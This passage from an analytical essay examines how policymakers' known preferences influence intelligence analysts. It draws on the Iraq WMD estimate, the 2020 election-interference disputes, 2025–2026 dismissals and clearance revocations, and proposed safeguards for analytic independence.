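Analysts at Central Command knew which answer was preferred, but editing, shared loyalties and work pressure were also present. To isolate the effect of that knowledge, a researcher would have to give similar experts the same evidence and randomly assign which answer each believes the client wants. The closest thing to such an experiment comes from the courts.

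For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders from their case files. In American courts, such assessments help to decide whether the state may confine an offender after his sentence ends. The researchers had earlier found that prosecution experts in real cases tended to give higher scores than defense experts, but lawyers may hire experts whose views already suit them. The 2013 study ruled out this explanation by assigning experts to a side at random.

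The participants first received training in two standard scoring systems. The researchers then led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defense had. Each met briefly with a lawyer who appeared to represent their side, then scored up to four files. Nobody told them what score to give, but it was obvious whether their side would prefer high or low scores.

One of the systems, the Psychopathy Checklist, requires considerable judgment. The expert rates 20 traits, such as lack of remorse, from 0 to 2. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The gap varied between files, and the largest was 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give the offender a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert would about 73 percent of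 the time, compared with 50 percent if the side made no difference.

The other system, Static-99R, relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions. Its largest gap was about 0.42 standard deviations, which corresponds to 62 percent. Strict scoring rules therefore seem to reduce but not remove the influence of the client's side. An intelligence estimate usually leaves at least as much to judgment as the Psychopathy Checklist does.

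The experiment supports preference shielding more directly than Latham's data do, because the experts were randomly assigned to sides. But besides learning what their side preferred, the experts met a lawyer, joined a side in a dispute, and may have hoped for more work. The experiment doesn't separate these influences. Because every expert had a side, it also can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defense's too low, or both. Intelligence analysts might be more resistant because their profession tells them not to take sides, but their careers depend on the institution they advise for much longer than a consultant's fee depends on one lawyer.

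Nobody appears to have repeated the trial exactly. In a related experiment, *Adversarial Allegiance*, McAuliff and Arter (2016) had about 100 experts on the reliability of child witnesses review a police interview with a child in a simulated abuse case, for either the prosecution or the defense. The experts' planned testimony favored the side that had hired them when the police had asked few leading questions, but not when the questioning was badly flawed. Knowing the client's preference may therefore matter most when the evidence leaves room for disagreement, as it did in the argument over Vietnam's village militias.

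## Iraq in 2002 and election interference in 2020

In September 2002 Congress asked for an estimate on Iraq's weapons before voting on whether to authorize a war. According to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, Vice President Dick Cheney said before the estimate was finished that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones. The analysts, who wrote the estimate in under three weeks, therefore knew which decision it would inform and which answer the White House expected. In 2020 the analysts who assessed foreign interference in the presidential election knew just as clearly what President Trump wanted to hear about Russia and China. Investigators examined whether this knowledge had changed what the analysts wrote in either case.

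### The October 2002 estimate

The estimate's title was *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. After the invasion, the CIA-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons. President George W. Bush then appointed a ten-member bipartisan panel, often called the Silberman-Robb commission after its chairmen, to explain the difference between the estimate and the group's findings. The panel published its report in 2005, and most of this comparison comes from its Iraq chapter, the WMD Commission's *Case Study*.

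| Subject | Estimate of October 2002 | Findings after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq was rebuilding its program and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade | No sign of an attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological weapons | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants for making more | No sign of stockpiles or mobile plants |
| Chemical weapons | Iraq had resumed production and probably held up to 500 metric tons | No substantial stockpiles and no credible sign of new production |
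| Drones | Iraq probably meant them to deliver biological agents | Iraq had other uses in mind |
| Missiles | Some could fly farther than the United Nations allowed | Correct |

The nuclear judgment relied heavily on high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Analysts at the State and Energy Departments thought Iraq more likely wanted them for conventional rockets, and they were right. But only the State Department dissented from the main conclusion that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. The Air Force disagreed with the judgment about drones.

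Patricia Wald, a retired federal judge who served on the commission, thinks the estimate hid how serious these disagreements were. *Analysts and Policymakers* (Wald, 2006) points out that the phrase "most agencies believe" gave every agency equal weight, although the Energy Department knew the most about centrifuges and the Air Force knew the most about drones. The public version sounded even more certain because it left out 15 of the original's 40 caveats.

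### What the inquiries found about pressure

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found no evidence that administration officials had tried to coerce, influence or pressure analysts to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons. Committee staff had interviewed more than 200 people. The WMD Commission reached the same conclusion after interviewing hundreds of officials and reading the president's daily intelligence briefs, which the White House had refused to show the Senate committee. The commission reported that analysts "universally asserted" that political pressure had never caused them to skew a judgment.

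The Senate finding divided the committee. Its Democrats said there was ample evidence that senior officials had intimidated analysts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had compared the 2002 estimate with earlier ones. Excerpts in its *Intelligence Failures* (2004) say the shift "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies unduly. In a separate response to the Senate report, the Carnegie Endowment (2004) asked how else to explain a year of changes that all described a worse threat.

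Critics later pointed to a British memo from July 2002. According to the memo, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, reported after talks in Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around" the policy of removing Saddam Hussein. Wald notes that the memo doesn't make clear who told whom to do what. The phrase could refer to officials choosing which intelligence to publicize, which would be politicization but would not show that analysts had changed their judgments.

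Pillar agrees that officials rarely bully analysts. He thinks they didn't need to, because everyone knew what the administration wanted. *Fixing the facts or missing the mark* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) distinguishes direct politicization, in which officials bully analysts, from indirect politicization, in which they signal which answers they will reward. The inquiries were much better suited to finding the direct kind than the indirect, because an analyst can't report a bias he never noticed.

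The commission heard evidence that knowledge of the coming war had affected the estimate. According to Wald, Energy Department participants said that they "went along" with the main nuclear judgment despite rejecting the centrifuge theory, because "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". Their remark shows that the agency that knew the most about the key evidence considered the timing of a policy when it decided whether to dissent. It doesn't show that anyone had pressured the department, or whether its officials feared the White House or only the embarrassment of being wrong. The estimate also cited other suspicious purchases, which might have persuaded some of them.

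Pillar describes another way that pressure could have affected the weapons estimate. The administration repeatedly asked the agencies for links between Iraq and al-Qaida, and supporters of the war accused intelligence officers of pursuing their own agenda. Pillar believes that disputes over the links left those officers less willing to start a second dispute, over weapons that nearly everyone thought Iraq had. If so, an investigator who asked only about pressure on the weapons judgments would miss part of the cause. Pillar was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia at the time, so he has an interest in blaming the political climate rather than the analysts' work.

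### The case for an honest mistake

American analysts suspected Iraq of seeking nuclear weapons long before George W. Bush took office. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer to having one than they thought, and Iraq then spent years deceiving inspectors. In 1997 they found no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. They estimated that it would need five to seven years to produce the material for a bomb, but said they couldn't tell whether that period had already begun.

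The commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had kept some weapons, but faulted analysts for coming to treat the suspicion as fact and demanding proof that Iraq had none. They dismissed Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. They also gave too little weight to the tubes' dimensions and material, which exactly matched those of rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

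Iraq's denial deserved little weight, since Iraq would have denied a nuclear program whether or not it had one. The tubes' match with the rockets deserved more. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst thinks rockets and centrifuges are equally likely, and that he would expect such a match 80 percent of the time if the tubes were for rockets but only 10 percent if they were for centrifuges. The match should make him 89 percent confident that the tubes are for rockets. If he decides instead that a clever enemy would have arranged the match, he'll stay at 50 percent, and hardly any evidence could change his mind.

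Analysts also thought they saw more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, at least partly because the United States had begun photographing the sites more often. This could happen without anyone slanting the intelligence.

Apparently, Saddam had destroyed his weapons to end sanctions but wanted Iran and Israel to believe he still had them. Wald says no one seriously raised this possibility. She blames analysts' assumptions, while Pillar thinks analysts' awareness of the administration's policy was almost certainly one reason they didn't look harder for alternatives. Both could be right, because it is easier to leave an assumption alone if challenging it would annoy the president.

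Foreign intelligence services, which didn't answer to Bush, also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. This supports the case for an honest mistake, though less strongly than if the services had collected their evidence independently. The dispute over whether Iraq was allied with al-Qaida also supports it. The administration wanted evidence of an alliance at least as much as it wanted evidence of weapons, but analysts had no prior belief in one and resisted. They seem to have been much easier to lead toward a conclusion they already found plausible.

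The political climate probably didn't create the belief in Iraqi weapons, but it may well have discouraged people from questioning it. Even the commission came close to saying so, finding it "hard to deny" that analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Wald believes history might have gone differently if the estimate had admitted how thin the evidence was.

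Organizational separation doesn't explain which agencies got the nuclear question right. The CIA, which belongs to no policy department, led the majority on the aluminum tubes. The State Department's analysts, who work alongside diplomats, rejected both the centrifuge theory and the conclusion that rested on it. Under Kent's doctrine, one would have expected the opposite result. Still, one estimate can't show that closeness to policymakers helps, and the Energy Department's technical knowledge had little to do with its organizational position.

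### Curveball

Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one Iraqi engineer, whom American officials code-named Curveball, and he had made the plants up. The foreign intelligence service handling him passed on more than 100 of his reports but wouldn't let American officers interview him.

The WMD Commission blamed the Defense Department's collectors for passing on Curveball's reports without checking him properly, and CIA analysts for relying on the reports too much because they fit what the analysts already believed. It also blamed intelligence leaders for never telling Secretary of State Colin Powell that some CIA officials had doubts, which grew more serious after the October estimate. Powell was trying at the time to remove questionable claims from his upcoming speech to the United Nations. The speech used Curveball's story, along with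 information from another source whom the government had officially discredited almost a year earlier.

The number of reports made the story look stronger than it was. Suppose an analyst starts out 50 percent confident that the plants exist, and thinks a report of them is three times as likely if they exist as if they don't. One report should raise his confidence to 75 percent. Five independent reports should raise it above 99 percent, but five from the same man should leave it not much higher than 75, because if one is a lie, the others probably are too. The commission found that the president's daily briefs created this false impression of confirmation by returning to the topic day after day.

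Curveball's reports began by 2000, before Bush became president, so the administration's preferences can't explain why analysts first took him seriously. Shielding analysts from those preferences would have left them just as willing to believe him. They needed to know more about the source, but the foreign intelligence service and their own colleagues kept them from learning it.

### The Pentagon's separate analysis

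Policymakers who dislike what analysts tell them can also produce their own analysis. Before the war, staff working for the Defense Department's under secretary for policy reviewed intelligence on Iraq and al-Qaida themselves. Tomes reports that Betts, the political scientist who defends mild politicization, counted this among the abuses of the period because the staff's assessments went straight to White House officials without the intelligence agencies' agreement. The dispute became public enough to prompt Davis's January 2003 paper on tensions between analysts and policymakers.

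Pillar accepts that policymakers must interpret events for themselves. He objects to how officials combined selected pieces of reporting to suggest an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaida. Intelligence officers could vouch for each piece but had no authority to say publicly that the overall picture was misleading.

Republicans and Democrats on the Senate committee had agreed to postpone a full examination of the Pentagon offices and the administration's public statements, and they didn't finish it until June 2008. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee concluded that the intelligence available at the time did not support several specific claims the administration had made about Iraq's weapons. Republican members called the exercise a waste of time and accused Democrats of cherry-picking, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate war report rebukes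 Bush, Cheney*.

Shielding the analysts would not have prevented any of this. It might even have made the Pentagon's reports more attractive to the White House, because their writers knew what the policymakers wanted.

### Should the stakes change the judgment?

Wald's lesson from Iraq was that analysts should require more certainty for some purposes than for others. Thin evidence of a weapons program may justify taking more satellite photographs but not an invasion. To apply this standard, analysts must know what policymakers intend to do with the finding, which conflicts with decision shielding.

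Her proposal would have encouraged the analysts who wrote the Iraq estimate to check Curveball more carefully, but it could also make reports harder to interpret. If analysts write that they can't confirm a weapons program, a policymaker won't know whether the evidence is weak or whether the analysts demanded more proof because of the prospect of war. An analyst who opposes the war would also have a respectable reason to withhold a finding that supports it. Analysts would be safer checking the evidence harder when the stakes are high but reporting the same probability whatever the report is for, and leaving policymakers to decide how much certainty an invasion requires.

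### Russia and China in 2020

The dispute over intelligence on interference in the 2020 election produced complaints about both leaders and analysts. In October 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee asked ODNI's analytic ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, to investigate possible politicization. He had already begun a review after ombudsmen at three agencies brought him complaints. In a memorandum to the committee dated January 6, 2021, he concluded that there had been politicization "from above and below".

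In his view, the worst example from above was a set of talking points about foreign interference that accompanied an official's statement on March 10, 2020. ODNI staff apparently wrote them, though nobody admitted it. Officials said that Richard Grenell, the acting Director of National Intelligence, helped shape them. Analysts warned that the points differed from what the agencies believed, but the drafters didn't fully take the warning into account.

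A memo on election threats followed in May. Analysts from several agencies had broadly agreed on the first drafts. The chair of the National Intelligence Council then rewrote the memo to open with what the agencies didn't know. Analysts thought this buried the threat, but he told Zulauf it was good practice to start with the gaps. Grenell held the memo for weeks, and it went through, in Zulauf's words, "what appears to be politically motivated editing". Zulauf had not interviewed Grenell, who had left the government.

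John Ratcliffe, the next director, insisted on adding material about China to an assessment in August. Analysts told Zulauf that the council's leaders had played up China while making the Russian threat sound "not too controversial". Some considered the published version an outrageous misrepresentation of their work.

Zulauf also criticized the analysts who worked on China, who seemed reluctant to bring their analysis forward because they tended to disagree with the administration's policies. He paraphrased their attitude as "I don't want our intelligence used to support those policies". He judged that such behavior would violate the rule that analysis must be independent of political considerations. The memorandum doesn't give the number of analysts who felt this way or identify the findings they held back.

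Career managers applied pressure too. In October, two national intelligence officers wrote a memo presenting alternative views on China's activities. CIA managers contacted council members who were on loan from the CIA and urged them to withdraw their support for it. Those members would eventually have to return to the agency, so the managers had some power over their careers. ODNI published the memo anyway.

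The Russian and Chinese assessments differed partly because the two groups of analysts used "influence" and "interference" differently. The council had defined the terms for Russia in a 2017 document but had no such document for China. Policymakers noticed that similar activities received different labels. Some edits that analysts regarded as political were attempts to make the reports consistent, and Zulauf thought some were probably justified.

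He also had ODNI's standards staff evaluate the assessments published between January and October 2020. They found no evidence of politicization in the texts, but he found such evidence in interviews and emails about how officials had edited, delayed and approved the assessments. As at Central Command, checking one stage of the work could miss what happened at another.

Zulauf wrote that analysts remembered Iraq in 2003 and reacted strongly to what they saw as history repeating itself. Some may have lost their objectivity because they felt they had to fight to keep others from misusing their work. Knowing how leaders would use intelligence may have made analysts in 2002 less willing to resist the White House's view, but it apparently made some in 2020 unwilling to supply findings that might support that view.

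### Ratcliffe's reply and the 2026 documents

Ratcliffe denied politicizing anything. He told Zulauf that he had departed from the analysts' position because of the intelligence he had seen, and that a senior leader who questions an assessment is not necessarily politicizing it. He accepted Zulauf's recommendations. But in December 2020 he considered delaying the final report on the election because he wanted it to give China more prominence, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Spy Chief Stirs Dispute Over China Election-Meddling Views* (2020). On January 7, 2021, he wrote that the majority view did not "fully and accurately" reflect the scope of China's efforts, The Washington Times (2021) reported.

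The majority concluded that China considered trying to change the outcome of the election but didn't try. A minority thought that China had taken at least some steps against Trump, mainly through social media and official statements. Neither group had any sign of China tampering with the voting itself.

Bower, Curlee and colleagues (2026), in *Everything Trump's Election Speech Did Not Prove*, defend the analysts. They argue that Russia's campaign was far more explicit, with covert personas and leaked material, while China acted cautiously and often in the open, so analysts could honestly describe the two countries differently. They add that the minority view did appear in the final assessment. They accept that the agencies may have handled dissent badly, but not that anyone covered up the truth. Curlee once worked in the CIA's China center, so she isn't a disinterested judge of its analysts.

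In July 2026 President Trump released newly declassified documents and said in a televised address that officials had hidden Chinese interference from him. The White House's *SETTING THE RECORD STRAIGHT* (2026) claims that one analyst admitted to "deliberately massaging" the president's daily brief to keep election intelligence out. *Newly Declassified Documents Describe China's Election Influence Efforts* (Gillmore, 2026), an article sympathetic to the White House, quotes an unnamed intelligence officer's email complaining that the agencies were "deliberately avoiding mentioning a connection to elections for non-substantive reasons".

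These quotations support Zulauf's criticism of the China analysts, and the email adds a complaint in an intelligence officer's own words, which his memorandum lacked. But the email is one officer's accusation against colleagues, and the officer doesn't say what the "non-substantive reasons" were. The White House also chose which documents to release and redacted many of them heavily. Bower and colleagues note that some appear to contain raw reports that no analyst had checked. In a July 2020 report in the same collection, the CIA stated that China did not then intend to interfere covertly to sway the result.

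Defense One's *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims* (2026) reports that the documents add detail about China's collection of American voter data, much of which was already public or for sale, but don't change the agencies' rejection of Trump's claims about the 2020 result. Some analysts may have improperly played down China and still reached the correct conclusion.

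Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence, the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to investigate how officials had hidden the intelligence, and raised the possibility of criminal charges. Ratcliffe, one of the main parties to the original dispute, was by then director of the CIA.

### Could anyone have hidden the preference or the decision?

Preference shielding would address the softening of reports on Russia. Managers who did not know that the subject was unwelcome at the White House would have had no reason to delay a paper about it. But the managers who dealt with the White House were the most likely to know, and Grenell and Ratcliffe were the president's appointees. Keeping the director out of the editing would have been more practical, and Zulauf was told that directors did not normally help review the council's assessments.

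Decision shielding would have addressed the China analysts' reluctance if it had kept them from knowing which policies their findings might support, because they would have had no policy reason to withhold those findings. But knowing that the administration wanted to be tougher on China than they did was enough to give them a reason. In the model of an adviser who wants a different policy, hiding the details does little good once the adviser knows the direction of the disagreement.

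Neither measure was feasible in 2002 or 2020. Cheney had announced his conclusions about Iraq, and Congress had asked for the estimate because of its coming vote. In 2020, Trump spoke constantly in public about Russia and China, and the analysts were assessing an election in which they could vote.

Zulauf recommended that Russia and China analysts spend time in each other's offices so that they would use the same definitions. ODNI might also have been able to give reviewers short descriptions of each foreign activity, with the country's name removed, and ask whether it counted as influence or interference. An experienced reviewer would still recognize some of the activities. The method would help only with choosing between those two labels, because judging what Beijing intended requires knowing that the evidence concerns Beijing.

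## Whether analysts stay independent when leaders can remove them

In 2002, policymakers tried to oust the national intelligence officer for Latin America and a State Department biological weapons expert over assessments of Cuba and Syria that did not fit the administration's views. Tomes, who takes the account from Betts, calls it an extreme case.

If such an attempt succeeds, analysts across the government can learn from one visible dismissal which answers are unwelcome. Preference shielding depends on their not knowing this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts think leaders are equally likely to want a "yes" or a "no" on some question. They also think leaders dismiss 10 percent of the people who give an unwelcome answer and 1 percent of those who give a welcome one. If a colleague answers "no" and is dismissed, everyone who hears about it should become 91 percent sure that "no"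 was unwelcome, which gives them a strong reason to avoid that answer.

Dismissal also weakens the protection that analysts get from being right. In Latham's account, presidents want to keep able directors, so a director who reports an unwelcome truth gains when events confirm it. But a leader who punishes analysts for unwelcome answers will not care that an answer was correct, and may have dismissed the analyst long before anyone finds out.

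### Dismissals and revoked clearances in 2025

In January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang, to invade the United States. Curlee, then on the National Security Council staff, passed the question on. She writes that it came from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, and that it matched the legal condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 almost word for word. The administration wanted to use that law to deport Venezuelans. The wording of the question therefore revealed both what the administration wanted to do and which answer would support it.

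Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* gives the sequence that followed:

- In February the council judged, in a classified assessment, that Venezuela's government was unlikely to be directing or enabling the gang's activities in the United States.
- In late March the press reported details of the assessment. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, called the leak a "politicization of intelligence".
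- In early April the council finished a revised version with softer language but the same judgment. Internal emails later showed that Gabbard's chief of staff had told the council's leaders to revise the assessment so that it could not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president.
- In early May the government released the revised version under the Freedom of Information Act.
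- Within days Gabbard fired the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her deputy chief of staff called them "Biden holdovers" and said she had removed them for "politicizing intelligence".

The emails are direct evidence of pressure on the text. The evidence about the dismissals is weaker, because it consists of their timing and the official reason for them, which was the same offense critics accuse Gabbard of. The two officials might have lost their posts anyway, since Gabbard had announced a 25 percent staff cut on April 30 and her office plainly wanted Biden-era officials gone. Still, the assessment very probably contributed, because they were dismissed days after the release and for a stated reason that concerned their intelligence work.

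Curlee writes that the chief of staff, Joe Kent, pressed the acting chair to "rethink" the finding, and she has no doubt that the chair lost his career because he held firm. She has her own grievance against this White House. It fired her in 2025, she says for being transgender, according to *‘Little lily pads’*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. She also admits that she once gave way herself. In Baghdad in March 2005, a general who was about to brief the president sat down at her laptop, changed "minimal progress" to "progress" and deleted a graph of rising attacks. He told her to print the result, and she did. She mentions no threat to her job, and his rank seems to have been enough to make her comply.

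The second prominent dismissal followed the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The Defense Intelligence Agency initially assessed that the strikes had set the Iranian program back by only a few months, while Trump said they had completely destroyed the sites. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Al Jazeera's *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب*, an Arabic summary of an article in The Atlantic, presents his dismissal as an example of what can happen to officials who contradict the official account. Curlee states that the assessment was the reason for it.

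The order of events fits her explanation but does not prove it. Betts points out in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that the assessment was "preliminary" and "low confidence", so the president could reasonably have doubted it. The administration also removed other senior officers. According to Just Security, it had dismissed the director of the National Security Agency earlier in the year without a formal explanation, and Betts mentions several generals and admirals who lost their posts or promotions over policy opinions.

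When leaders often dismiss people for unrelated reasons, analysts learn less from each dismissal. If leaders dismissed 15 percent of those who gave unwelcome answers and 5 percent of those who gave welcome ones, analysts in the earlier example would be only 75 percent sure that "no" was unwelcome. That belief could still affect what they write, even if they had misread the leaders' motive.

Intelligence work requires a security clearance, so revoking one can end a career without a dismissal. It can also hurt people who have left government for private jobs that require a clearance. According to Curlee, on his first day back in office Trump revoked the clearances of 51 former officers who had spoken about Russian election interference. In August 2025, Gabbard publicly revoked 37 more, including that of a respected expert on Russia, citing "politicization or weaponization of intelligence".

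The motive is less uncertain here because Gabbard's stated reason concerned how these people had handled intelligence, though her reason doesn't show that any of them mishandled it. Many had worked on the investigation of Russian interference in 2016, and none faced an actual accusation of wrongdoing, according to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026). Analysts could conclude that they might lose their livelihood under one president because of work they did for another.

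### The administration's case

The administration says it is correcting political bias it inherited. At a Cabinet meeting in April 2025, CIA director John Ratcliffe said he was restructuring the agency to eliminate "well-documented politicization" by "bad actors in the past".

There is some evidence of earlier bias. The Intercept (2024) reports that John Gentry, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst during the Obama administration, described "politicization by omission", in which regular updates left out subjects that might displease superiors. He also said that superiors told analysts to avoid specific terms that might prompt criticism of the administration's policy. These are one man's recollections, but the ODNI ombudsman also found that China analysts in 2020 were reluctant to supply intelligence that might support Trump's policies, which suggests that the administration did not invent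 the problem.

In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered 19 CIA reports retracted or substantively revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had picked them out after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. According to the CIA (2026), an internal review under Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, agreed that the 19 fell short of professional standards. Even if the board reviewed only 200 reports, it objected to fewer than one in ten.

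The CIA released redacted versions of three reports, on women's role in recruiting for violent white extremist movements (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (July 2020, in Trump's first term). The announcement said the three deviated from "the President's expectations" that analysts stay independent of any audience, agenda or policy viewpoint. That requirement comes from ODNI's Directive 203, which is meant to protect analysis from political leaders, so a president's expectations are an odd standard for judging compliance.

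Critics first objected to who had selected the reports for retraction. Senator Mark Warner argued that intelligence professionals should judge analytic integrity, and that political appointees on the board had prompted the retractions (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). According to Stabile's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (2026), the board's members include Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman known for disputing the agencies' findings about 2016, and Katie Miller, Stephen Miller's wife. The internal review did little to answer this objection, because the deputy who led it worked for Ratcliffe.

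Critics also defended the reports. Former officials who read all three found no bias or poor workmanship and thought the reports simply reflected earlier administrations' policy priorities. A former senior reviewer of the president's daily brief agreed in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, writing that the reports made clear judgments, cited their evidence and did not recommend a policy. Stabile adds that the report on extremism focused on supporters of groups including two that the first Trump administration had named in its counterterrorism strategy, and he thinks events have confirmed the report's main judgment.

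A report can be accurate and still serve an agenda if analysts chose its subject to please the people in power, and in their defense the former officials partly concede that politics influenced the choice. But policymakers are entitled to choose which questions analysts study. To show that these reports broke the rules, the CIA would need evidence that politics affected the answers, and the three released texts don't seem to provide it. The public cannot judge the other 16 reports, which the CIA did not release with these three.

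An analyst punished in 2026 for work done in 2015 could not have known what a CIA director would want 11 years later. That uncertainty might encourage honesty, as in the models of advice. But the advisers in those models have to give an answer, whereas a real analyst can avoid the subject, which is the safest choice if any answer might offend someone later.

### What analysts have reported

The CIA's ombudsman surveys employees every year about the objectivity of their work. In July 2026 Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic that the number worried about political influence had risen "significantly" since Trump's return. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* quotes him as saying that the survey is voluntary, that the CIA had not published the results, and that it was unclear how many people had responded. Several people familiar with the survey described it to Harris on condition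 of anonymity.

Respondents objected to the dismissals over the Venezuela assessment and to Gabbard's clearance revocations, so analysts seem to have noticed what happened to their colleagues. But Al Jazeera reports that most respondents were satisfied with their immediate managers and said they still tried to protect the independence of their work. A CIA spokeswoman responded that the agency remained committed to independent analysis and cited recent successful operations as evidence of its competence, though those successes don't show whether analysts feel free to deliver bad news.

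Without figures, nobody outside the agency can tell how large the increase was. ODNI's 2022 survey of all the intelligence agencies provides a partial baseline. In it, 18 percent of respondents said they had experienced distortion or suppression of analysis in the past year, and just over a third of those said it happened at least monthly. The question covered distortion for any reason, including disputes unrelated to politics. That may explain how Zulauf, in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, could conclude from surveys and evaluations that politicization was rare.

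Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in November 2026 that he had seen a legally required survey of the intelligence workforce, and that it showed employees beginning to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025. He also said there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitated to write on controversial subjects, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies*, another Reuters report. Himes has read material that the public has not, but he is a political opponent of the administration and gave no figures.

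Two former officials and one current official told Reuters that some of the remaining analysts were careful not to write assessments at odds with the White House's views because they feared retaliation. This is the most direct claim of self-censorship, but Reuters did not name the officials, and they did not say which subjects analysts were avoiding. Five current and former officials also told Reuters that the National Intelligence Council had produced no assessment focused on the war with Iran. Fear could explain this, but so could staff cuts and the CIA's withdrawal from co-authoring the council's work.

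Analysts still gave at least one unwelcome warning. Intelligence History's *Estimating the estimators* lists a March 2026 Washington Post story about an intelligence report warning that a large-scale war was unlikely to oust Iran's regime. Curlee blames politicized intelligence for the White House's surprise when the regime survived the death of its supreme leader, but the Post's story suggests that policymakers may have ignored the analysts' warning on this point.

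Together, the surveys and interviews make it likely that fear has affected some analysts' choices. They do not show how many assessments have changed, or whether any particular decision went wrong as a result. Surveys of current employees may also miss a lasting effect, because they exclude analysts who have resigned. The CIA offered its whole workforce a buyout in February 2025. If the people most willing to argue with leaders were also the most willing to leave, those who stayed could report less pressure while producing more agreeable work.

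### A new director

Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, a housing finance official. Within days, Pulte fired six employees and sent 45 others back to their home agencies. A source told CBS News that those who left had no tasks or only outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). A SpyTalk headline from the same week described some of those dismissed as top experts on the world's trouble spots. Neither account establishes that any of them were removed because of something they wrote.

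The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as the permanent director in July, 51 to 47, and he took office in August. He set out to return ODNI to its traditional work and removed a team that Gabbard had created to declassify old files, according to Palmer's summary of a New York Times report (*Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, 2026). By early November he was asking some former staff to come back. This effort had so far focused on people whom the cuts had sent back to their home agencies, according to an NBC News report cited by Lynch in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*.

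A US official told Reuters that Clayton, unlike Gabbard, recognized the value of the National Intelligence Council. If so, its analysts may have less to fear for now. But Clayton has fired several officials, and an analyst deciding whether to write something unwelcome also has to consider how the next director might react.

### Safeguards that do not depend on ignorance

Some safeguards let analysts know what leaders want but try to protect them when they report honestly. Keeping the CIA separate from the policy departments was supposed to provide this protection. Betts writes that CIA analysts traditionally ran no career risk when they contradicted a policy department, but that this autonomy now seems to have disappeared. Separation offers little protection from a president who chooses the head of the agency and expects loyalty.

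Secure tenure would protect most directly against removal, but the council's leaders did not have it. The director ordered their dismissals, so only the president could have overruled her. Betts suggests giving the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director fixed terms that, like the FBI director's, do not end when a new president takes office. That would help only if presidents respected the terms. Trump fired FBI director James Comey in 2017, less than four years into a ten-year term.

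Betts also suggests that a president could choose a director from the other party, as Kennedy did with McCone. But McCone sent back the pessimistic draft on Vietnam, so such a choice may do more to build public trust than to protect analysts.

Curlee's proposals would make it harder for leaders to remove officials quietly. If a director removed the council's chair or a national intelligence officer, Congress would receive written notice and an independent review by the ombudsman. An officer who loses a clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing can already appeal to a panel, but the head of the agency can ignore its findings. Curlee would make those findings binding and forbid leaders to revoke former officials' clearances in bulk.

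The council's conclusion about Venezuela came through the revision intact, and the public could eventually read it, but publication did not protect the council's leaders. Published dissents also preserve analysts' judgments, because a leader who rejects a minority view still has to leave it in the document. However, the 2026 retractions showed that a later director can withdraw finished work. Just Security proposes that Congress require agencies to disclose significant changes to major assessments and keep the wording from before political appointees edited it. It also warns that fewer dissents could mean that analysts have become afraid to disagree.

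Publicity can also provoke retaliation. Press reports about the Iran assessment prompted the administration to attack it, and Betts argues that internal debate would be calmer if fewer disputes leaked. He may be right about Iran, but in the Venezuela case more secrecy would have kept the public from learning that the council disagreed with the administration.

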